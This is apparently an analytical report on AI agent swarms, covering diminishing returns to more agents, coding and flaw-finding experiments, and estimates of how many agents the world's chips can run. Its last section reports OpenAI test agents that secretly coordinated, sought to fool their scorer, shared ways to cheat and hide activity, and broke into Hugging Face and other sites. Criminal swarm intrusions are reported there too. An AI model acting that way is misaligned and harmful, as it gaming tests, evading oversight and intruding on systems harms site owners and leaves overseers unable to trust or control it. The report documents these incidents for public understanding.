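An operator who buys 6,500 times as many agent-hours as another may not get 6,500 times as much done. The advantage is small if the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, but if results keep improving as the swarm grows, operators with the largest budgets can get results that nobody else can.

Toby Ord has estimated how fast the returns fall off, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. Ord compared adding agents with letting a single agent use more tokens. Ten times as many agents did about as well as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. Economists see a similar loss when teams of people grow, and call it "stepping on toes". As a formula:

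benefit of n agents = n^λ

The benefit of a swarm is how many times more tokens a single agent would need to do as well as the swarm. If λ were 1, no tokens would be wasted. Ord's figure of three to five corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

By this formula, a 6,500-fold advantage in agents becomes an effective advantage of between 80-fold and 470-fold. An operator with fewer agents can make up some of the remaining gap by taking longer. Suppose one agent could finish a job with $1,000 of tokens. At a λ of 0.5, a hundred agents would need $10,000 of tokens and finish ten times sooner. At 0.7, they would need about $4,000 and finish 25 times sooner. Ord concludes that the main reason to use a swarm is speed, so an operator who can wait could do the same work for much less money.

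Ord notes, though, that after about a million tokens a lone agent has to compress its record of earlier work, which probably slows its progress, and that the usual measurements stop before that point. Beyond it, larger swarms may become competitive. Ord isn't sure how much they would gain, because agents in a swarm also have to rely on summaries of what the others are doing. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote about 13 million tokens each, so the formula may not hold for work on that scale.

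### Cursor's SQLite experiment

The returns also depend on how well the agents coordinate. In July 2026, the coding company Cursor had swarms rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The swarms had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the working program or the internet, according to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor scored each swarm's program by the share of millions of database queries it answered correctly. The agents didn't know about this test.

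Each swarm assigned planning and coding to separate agents, called planners and workers, so no agent had to keep the whole project in its context. Lin suspects that this division matters more than having many agents working at once, because a single agent on a long job tends either to lose sight of the goal or to do the details badly.

Cursor tested four model setups, each with an old and a new version of its coordination software. GPT-5.5 both planned and did the work in one setup, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned the work and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did it.

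After four hours, the swarms with the new software scored between 73% and 85%, and those with the old software scored between 11% and 77%. All four swarms with the new software later reached 100%, but their costs ranged from $1,339 for the Opus and Composer mix to $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles.

| | GPT-5.5 in both roles | Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | $1,192 | $928 |
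| Workers | $9,373 | $411 |
| Total | $10,565 | $1,339 |

Planning cost about the same in both runs, so nearly all of the saving came from the workers. Lin says that only a few parts of a large job, such as deciding how to divide it up, need a frontier model, and that cheaper models can then follow detailed instructions. Using Fable 5 as the planner instead of Opus 4.8 made the whole run substantially more expensive. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token, but its planning bill was slightly smaller because it used far fewer tokens. The extra expense came from its workers, which used several times as many tokens as Opus's did.

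The two Grok 4.5 runs show that bad coordination can waste a lot of money. The old swarm made 68,000 changes to the code in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents make incompatible changes to the same file. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, had 7,771 of these conflicts. Planners unaware of one another also built the same component more than once, and Cursor had to pause the run. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

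Under the new system, planners settle design questions themselves and record their decisions in shared documents. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. When a file grows so large that all the workers are editing it, another agent splits it up. These extra agents cost money, but an operator pays as much for discarded work as for useful work, and the old swarm discarded a lot. With Fable 5 as the planner, both versions eventually passed the whole test, but the old swarm used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, while the new one used 9,908.

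Cursor sells tools of this kind, and Composer is its own model, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It seems to have run each combination only once. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Cursor compared versions of its software and mixes of models, not swarms of different sizes, and it reported no run with a single agent, so the experiment can't show how much a swarm gains over one agent. It does show that extra agents can add very little to a badly organised swarm. A small operator can buy software that organises a swarm well.

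### Teams of coding agents on 200 programs

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 200 tasks. In each task, the agents received a program they could run but not look inside, along with its documentation, and had to write one that behaved the same way. The programs ranged from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. In each team, a lead agent divided the task among workers and combined their results. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller Terra and the still smaller Luna.

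All-Sol teams did better than Sol alone, especially on the easier tasks, but cost three to seven times as much. They also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, which is surprising if speed is the main reason to use a swarm. One cause is that the teams did more work in total instead of dividing up the work a single agent would do. A single agent used its tools about 20 times per task, and a team used them between 44 and 140 times. In some teams, the lead also sat idle until its workers finished.

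To find where extra spending did the most good, Samway and colleagues calculated:

efficiency = (team's score − single agent's score) ÷ (team's cost − single agent's cost)

Swarms gained the most per dollar when workers helped only with planning. When Sol workers explored the original program and reported to the lead, which wrote and tested the code itself, each extra $100 added 3.8 points. When workers helped at every stage, the team scored about the same but cost twice as much, so each extra $100 added only 1.4 points. Replacing the Sol planners with Luna raised the gain to 51 points per $100. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol working alone and cost more.

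The researchers then gave a Sol lead 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. Two planners raised the score 3.2% above the single agent's, and sixteen raised it 7.1%, so eight times as many planners slightly more than doubled the gain. When the workers wrote or tested code instead, adding more than four brought no further gain. More writers left the lead with more separate files to fit together, and more testers gave it little new information.

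The 17-agent team with sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of about five agents and cost 70% less. Samway and colleagues ran it only once, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. Still, the result favours operators who can't afford to use the best model for every agent.

Teams need a good lead. A team with Terra in charge of Luna workers scored 10.3% lower than Sol on its own. Letting agents message one another while they worked made no clear difference to Sol and Terra teams and lowered Luna teams' scores by 4.4 to 7.1 points, so it didn't make up for weaker models.

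Cheap worker agents wrote good code for Cursor but not for Samway and colleagues, probably because Cursor's agents had a manual that spelled out what the program should do. Samway and colleagues' agents had to work out much of that by experiment. On a smaller set of tasks that came with the files already laid out and tests to pass, Samway and colleagues found that extra workers helped most with writing code. The best use of a bigger team therefore depends on which part of the job limits progress.

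### Why copies of one model add so little

In 1913, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling together each contribute less as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) looked for a similar effect in groups of AI agents answering the same question in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Copies of one model often give the same answer, even though the agents don't slack off, and each repeated answer costs as much as the first.

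Their law gives R, the share of the agents that add independent information:

R = 1 ÷ (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

N is the number of agents, so N × R is the effective size of the team. The constant c reflects how strongly the agents' answers agree, and β is how quickly that agreement weakens as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c, however many agents the operator adds. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or above, the effective size grows in proportion to N.

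Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents on multiple-choice questions, graduate-level science questions and mathematical word problems. They mostly used the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B and ran checks on other models. The agents answered alone and then revised their answers twice. In a debate, each agent saw all the others' answers. In one comparison, it saw only its own earlier answer, and in another, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

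The next table applies the law to the word problems, using rounded values from the paper: c = 0.57 and β = 0 for debate, and c = 0.34 and β = 0.25 for agents that saw only their own answers. The last row extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested in the paper.

| Agents | Effective size when debating | Effective size when rechecking alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 29 |

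Debate made the agents' answers more alike, but it didn't make the teams more accurate than rechecking their own work did. On the word problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% with either method. Reading answers to unrelated questions left the agents' answers about as varied as rechecking did. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the benefit comes from taking a second look, which doesn't require a swarm. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

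Combining different models helped more. A team of Qwen, Llama and Ministral had a c of 0.35 on the word problems, which raises the limit on its effective size from about 1.8 to 2.9.

Paying for stronger models can reduce the returns from adding agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna put the cost of a debate at about a tenth of a cent per problem with small models and about $1 with frontier reasoning models. The stronger models also tended to agree more. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, set to reason at length before answering, had an effective size of only 1.02. Some of that agreement is good, since agents that can all solve a problem will give the same answer, but in that case the operator gains nothing by paying for the other four.

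The law fits the data closely, and measurements on teams of five or fewer predicted the results for larger teams to within about 12% on average. But all the agents in a team had the same job, answering the same short question. A swarm that divides a long job among its members wastes much less on repetition. A swarm that can check its answers by computer needs only one agent to succeed, so a rare different answer can be worth the cost of all the repeated ones.

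### Searching software for flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, a job that divides easily. In one version, independent agents each searched a part of the code assigned by Anthropic. In the coordinated version, 45 agents chose where to search, talked on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent then decided which findings were new and valid. Both versions in the table used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

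| | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Coordinated agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |

Within the core code, which the independent agents were told to search, Anthropic found the two methods comparable per token. The coordinated agents appear three times as efficient overall, but about half of their finds were outside the core code. Much of their advantage may therefore have come from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find, and Anthropic could have given the independent agents the same freedom.

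The swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so the last dollar spent yielded about as many as the first. A large budget is therefore useful to a defender, or anyone else who needs to find as many flaws as possible. An attacker may need only one, and so gains less from a bigger swarm. The swarm found 266 flaws but missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents had found, so there were still more to find. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a coordinated swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

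### Whether training will improve the returns

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents to a swarm helps it get through many problems faster but adds much less to its ability to solve harder ones. The gains on hard problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether, so Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs.

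Naam cites OpenAI as a sign of diminishing returns. Token use per researcher there rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about swarms, because experiments also need chips, and a chip shortage would limit experiments however many agents OpenAI ran. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than one would want, and that returns could improve if agents found better ways to divide problems.

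Ord's estimate is less pessimistic, although Clark quotes Ord as having hoped for a lower λ, which would have made runaway AI progress less likely. The two positions may be closer than they look, because λ converts extra agents into extra tokens for one agent, and those tokens also bring diminishing returns on hard problems.

Epoch AI was more optimistic in August 2025 and predicted that companies would train models to work together. At the time, developers mostly arranged swarms by hand, with fixed roles and written rules for how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected models to learn to make these choices themselves and settle conflicts when their work overlapped. It already saw large gains from parallel work in Claude Research, which did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test and cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Much of the improvement came from using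 more tokens, but Epoch AI argued that a single agent couldn't have made good use of that many in one context.

The prediction has partly come true. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, a February 2026 report by the Chinese company Moonshot on the model Kimi K2.5 described a trainable lead agent that starts its own specialists. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to organise agents much as they build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits he was wrong and now considers organising work "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

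Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, and all the games were bad. It also measured the share of the agents' proposed changes that made it into the shared code. That share fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running newer models got most of their changes in, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and kept most of their changes. Assigning the agents roles, or putting one in charge, made little difference.

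Instructions written by people still helped in other tests. In Samway and colleagues' study, a lead that worked alongside its workers often finished before they did, which lowered the team's score by about 6 points. Telling the lead to collect every report before finishing eliminated that loss. A model could presumably learn that rule in training. It may be harder to train copies of one model to think differently from each other. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code.

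### Which tasks suit a large swarm

Naam's view fits tasks whose steps depend on one another. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents could bring large gains on work that divides into parallel parts, but small gains or losses on work that has to be done in order. In Carlini's compiler project, for example, lecture slides from UT Austin report that one problem could block all 16 agents when the only job left was to make the Linux operating system start. Extra agents didn't help until the operator changed how the test worked.

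Decisions that depend on combining scattered facts are harder when split among agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as whom to hire. Each agent had some of the facts, and the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

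Epoch AI's view fits work that can be split into parts that need little shared context, such as researching many separate questions or writing software from a detailed specification. Epoch AI believes that most economically important tasks can be split this way, but calls the actual share an open problem.

Many harmful tasks are even easier to split among agents. A thousand agents writing to a thousand different people don't need to share anything, so a small fraudster gets about as much from each dollar as a large one. A large operator can do more in total, but a thousand small ones with the same combined budget can do just as much.

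Where returns diminish with size, many small swarms on separate targets achieve more than one large swarm. At a λ of 0.5, a single swarm of 10,000 agents does as much work as 100 agents would if none of their effort were wasted. Split into 100 swarms of 100, each with its own target, the same agents do the work of 1,000. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the largest operator's advantage without making swarms in general less harmful. A large swarm still does better against a single hard target that no small swarm could reach, provided its agents can divide up the work.

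## How many agents the world's chips can run and who controls them

A hundred small swarms need about as much computing as one large swarm with the same number of agents. All of them run on the same limited supply of chips, which sets a ceiling on how many agents can work at once:

agents running at once = computing available for inference ÷ computing used per agent

The ceiling rises when companies install more chips, devote less of their computing to training, or find ways to run each agent on less.

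### Epoch AI's estimate

In October 2026, Li and Bye estimated this ceiling for Epoch AI. They started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that holds the model's weights and each agent's context. A shortage of this memory limits how many AI chips companies can build. Li and Bye projected shipments of it for 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips those shipments could equip. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

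Stewart estimated that the world's chips could run 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models. If every agent ran Claude Fable 5, the figure would be 30 to 60 million. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion.

An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. The frontier agents would therefore work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This comparison covers only hours, and agents often work faster than people but less reliably.

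Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's own test result of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. Each chip could run only one to five frontier agents, however.

If the world's chips could run 100 million frontier agents, 1% of that capacity would run a million agents, enough for 100 swarms of 10,000, the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. If each run took 88 hours, those swarms could complete about 10,000 runs a year. But at current prices, money would run out long before chips did, because a million agents at $7 per agent-hour would cost about $61 billion a year, more than the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026.

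### How firm the estimate is

Most of these chips don't exist yet. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, nearly two thirds of the three-year total will ship in 2027. Data centres need time to install them, so many may not run any agents until 2028.

The estimate also counts every chip as if it ran agents. Companies need some chips for training and research, and OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If half of the world's new chips ran agents, the frontier range would drop to between 15 and 85 million. Li and Bye assumed a 20% share when estimating what companies could earn from paying customers. At that share, the range would be 6 to 34 million.

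The amount of text each agent reads matters even more. In May, Epoch AI modelled the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing. It assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The last column of the table divides Epoch's results by its minimum speed of 35 tokens a second.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Agents writing without a pause |
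|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Reading 16 times as much text cuts the number of agents by a factor of 40. The middle row gives about 50 agents per chip, close to Nvidia's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because the model ignores text cached from earlier steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test based on coding agents' work in which the cache supplied over 95% of the text.

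The leading laboratories also keep their models' designs secret, so outsiders have to guess how much computing each agent needs. The upper end of Li and Bye's range for frontier models is nearly six times the lower end.

### Why an earlier estimate was so much lower

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It based this figure on the roughly 19 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's models could produce and an estimate of how many tokens equal one person's working day.

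It estimated this in two ways. The first is based on how fast people think, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and gives 80 million workers. The second is based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for a software task that takes a person an hour, 100,000 to 1 million, and gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

The 2025 estimate measures how much human work the tokens could replace, while the 2026 estimate counts running agents and compares their hours with people's. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million a day, so the 2025 estimate's 19 trillion tokens a day would be the output of about 6 million agents. Counting each agent as 4.2 workers, as the 2026 estimate does, gives 26 million workers, nearly four times the 2025 figure from the same tokens. The rest of the difference comes mainly from the number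 of chips, because the 2025 estimate covered the chips that one company used for inference and the 2026 estimate covers three years of production for everyone.

### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five leading laboratories used for research, training and inference in December 2025. It measures this in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

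| Laboratory | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the laboratories used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and the laboratories used about half.

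The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but about half of that went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. Meta owned about a tenth and used much of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show people.

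Rental also lets computing capacity move quickly between rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

The chips are also concentrated geographically. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American rules on data centres would therefore cover most of the supply. Export controls are harder to enforce. Trade records described by Stewart suggest, but don't prove, that smugglers moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

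### Whether outsiders can get enough computing

At least half of the world's AI computing was probably outside the five laboratories at the end of 2025, but it was already in use. Epoch AI says the likely users include smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and operators of systems that recommend posts, generate images or control robots. Someone who wants to run a swarm has to outbid these users or find a cloud company with unused chips.

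A swarm needs very few of the world's chips, though. At Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, 10,000 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 174 GB300s. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the swarm would fit in three racks. Nvidia had sold about 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip per hour, running the swarm for 88 hours would cost about $77,000. The swarm would be as large as OpenAI's but much less capable, since OpenAI used a stronger model.

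A frontier model would need far more hardware. At one to five agents per chip, 10,000 agents would take 2,000 to 10,000 GB300s, or 28 to 139 racks. A newcomer would find it hard to rent that many chips at short notice. The operator would also need the model's weights. The leading laboratories don't publish these, so in practice the operator would have to buy access to the model from them.

The laboratories' share of the chips is likely to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

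But outsiders could still have much more computing than they do now. If the world's total tripled every year, it would grow almost 16-fold in two and a half years. Even if the outsiders' share fell from 80% to 60% over that time, their computing would grow nearly 12-fold. The smaller share would weaken their position against the leading laboratories, but it wouldn't make it any harder for them to find three racks.

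### How demand can undo falling prices

Cheaper agents attract more use. If prices fall tenfold and people use 30 times as many tokens, they spend three times as much. If they use only eight times as many, they spend 20% less. Economists call the first response the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

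If engineers cut the computing needed for each task tenfold and people run 30 times as many tasks, they need three times as many chips. If supply falls short, the operators who gain most from each agent-hour will outbid the rest. A software firm that would otherwise pay an engineer $120 an hour can afford a high price for an agent. A spammer who earns a few cents from each agent-hour can't, although a criminal expecting a large ransom might.

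In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and chips' capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. It expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. Signs of scarcity had already appeared, as the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% in 2026 and Anthropic had reduced how much its customers could use at peak times.

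The evidence on demand is weak because it comes mostly from the total number of tokens that Google and other providers process, and these totals don't distinguish large models from small ones. If small models account for most of the growth, demand for chips has grown much more slowly than demand for tokens.

Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI thought in May. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used a measure that includes memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, which is still well short of tenfold but faster than the 2.6-fold growth in computing power alone.

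Contrary to the forecast, OpenAI and Anthropic both lowered the list prices of their best models in the autumn. Competition may have outweighed scarcity, or the companies may be rationing access instead of charging more.

Computing would have to become far scarcer to cancel the fall in the cost of a given task. If that cost would otherwise fall fivefold in a year, a 30% rise in the price of computing reduces the fall to 3.8-fold. The price would have to rise fivefold to cancel it. Price increases similar to those seen so far can therefore delay the spread of today's large swarms, but would not stop it.

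### Whether there could be too many chips

Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, doubts that lower prices will increase total spending. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, or about 18 times as many each year, but prices have fallen almost as fast. On this view, companies can't count on cheaper tokens to pay for all the chips they are buying. *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, from the investment firm Apollo, suggests that people may want unlimited computing only when it is effectively free.

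Customer spending at the leading laboratories has nonetheless grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Stewart's October figure was $65 billion. Better models probably explain much of this growth, so it doesn't show how people would respond to lower prices alone.

Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the computing in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, that would pay for between a fifth and two fifths of this 20%. Unless demand grows faster, companies will have to cut prices, leave chips idle or cancel orders.

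A chip glut would help small operators most. Cloud companies with idle chips would have good reason to rent them cheaply to almost anyone, including customers they would turn away in a shortage.

### Limits on building more

Memory is the tightest constraint in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Agents add to the demand because their cached context takes up memory. Downing warns that this could worsen a memory shortage that was already getting worse in October 2026.

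Advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit, is another possible bottleneck. Its share of component spending fell from 19% to 15% over the same period, but it may still have been scarce, since spending on memory may have grown faster. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand capacity, and that customers were still asking for more.

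Data centres also need electricity and a connection to the grid. In Nvidia's test, GB300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported about 61,400 agents per megawatt. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts, 16 times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The requirement could be higher, since Nvidia has an incentive to publish favourable results. Nvidia's older H200 chip supported only 2,600 agents per megawatt in the same test, so a company that can't get a larger grid connection could run many more agents by replacing its old chips.

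These constraints have so far slowed growth but not stopped it. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Some suppliers are still expanding much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

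Money may become the harder limit. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, they can't keep quadrupling their computing unless that spending more than doubles each year. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, and each new generation would be more efficient.

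### From the number of agents to the number of operators

The world's chips could support a hundred million agents whether five laboratories ran 20 million each or 10 million people ran ten each. If each of OpenClaw's 3.2 million users ran ten frontier agents around the clock, that would be 32 million agents, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Each user would pay about $600,000 a year at the current price of $7 per agent-hour, so almost none of them could afford it.

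A shortage of chips would affect large swarms on frontier models much more than small ones on cheap models. If scarcity tripled every price, a Navier–Stokes run would cost nearly $20 million instead of $6.5 million, and fewer companies would attempt one. A swarm of 1,000 fake personas would cost $45 a day instead of $15, which millions of people could still afford.

Most agents will probably run on chips owned by a few large companies, no matter how many people run swarms. Those companies could cut off a customer, as the sellers of models can, but they can't tell from the size of an order whether 10,000 agents on three rented racks are testing software or attacking it.

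## Who has caused harm with swarms so far and what limits them besides cost

The best-documented attack by a swarm began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

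In other cases, criminals and spies have used groups of agents on purpose. They had far less computing power than OpenAI, but some of them harmed many more people.

### OpenAI's test agents

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. On their message board they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. METR believes that OpenAI had never built the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest.

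According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers (the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets), downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Within 13 hours of taking over one worker, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also misused a customer's account at another company and someone's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that apply to its paying customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

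Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were using an improvised message board. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Other OpenAI agents had been using DseWiki, the German programmers' wiki that prompted Houston's essay, as a message board since May. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. One agent can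 use several names, so the number of agents is unknown. The person most affected was the site's moderator, who spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report, and disputes that the agents' tampering was attempted hacking.

Within days, researchers had found similar activity elsewhere. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents using other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI site, making nearly 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, and requesting one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. Later that month, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) reported the same sort of heavy traffic at the United Nations.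 In *It’s the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, lists an attack on the code-sharing site RubyGems and intrusions into Australian government websites.

Most of these sites seem to have suffered only a nuisance. The FBI data was already public, and the teacher's wiki gained some strange links.

### Criminals and spies

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators ranged from state espionage groups to one activist. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for their break-ins, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

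The table sets four of these operations beside OpenAI's two best-known incidents.

| Operator | Agents | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, testing its models | About 1,200 communicating, about 700 attacking | Hugging Face, and customers of two other companies | Private code and data copied |
| OpenAI, agents on the wiki | Unknown, using 3,700 names | DseWiki | More than 15,000 edits to clean up |
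| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | 13 collecting material on a schedule, plus swarms of unknown size | About 50 organisations | Student and citizen records stolen |
| French-speaking activist working alone | Unknown | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | At least 14 breached |
| Russian-speaking criminals | Unknown | About 30 AI companies in four days | Never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
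| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Unknown | Software companies, an airline and others | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company |

Anthropic seldom says how many agents an operator had. The Chinese-speaking group's lead agents divided work among "many subagents", which could mean ten or several hundred. The number of agents is a poor measure of harm. The activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then built a search engine to look up the targeted movement's supporters by name. For a month the activist's agents ran entirely on stolen API keys, the passcodes that let software use a paid service, so someone else paid for the computing.

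These people also had to choose the targets, review what the agents brought back and turn stolen data into money themselves. Anthropic adds that in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the operation.

Attempts to sway public opinion were much less successful. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites, backed by more than 250 fake commenters. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and drew little response from real readers. The operation was much closer to an ordinary content farm than to the persona swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear. In several of its nine influence cases, Anthropic stepped in before the operator could build an audience, so its early intervention may partly explain the failures. The operations that reached the most people used state-run radio and television and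 did not need a swarm.

### Whether the harm comes from few operators or many

OpenAI ran every test swarm in these reports that anyone has traced to an operator. To prevent those accidents, a government would have had to deal with only one company, which fits the argument that trouble comes from a few well-funded laboratories.

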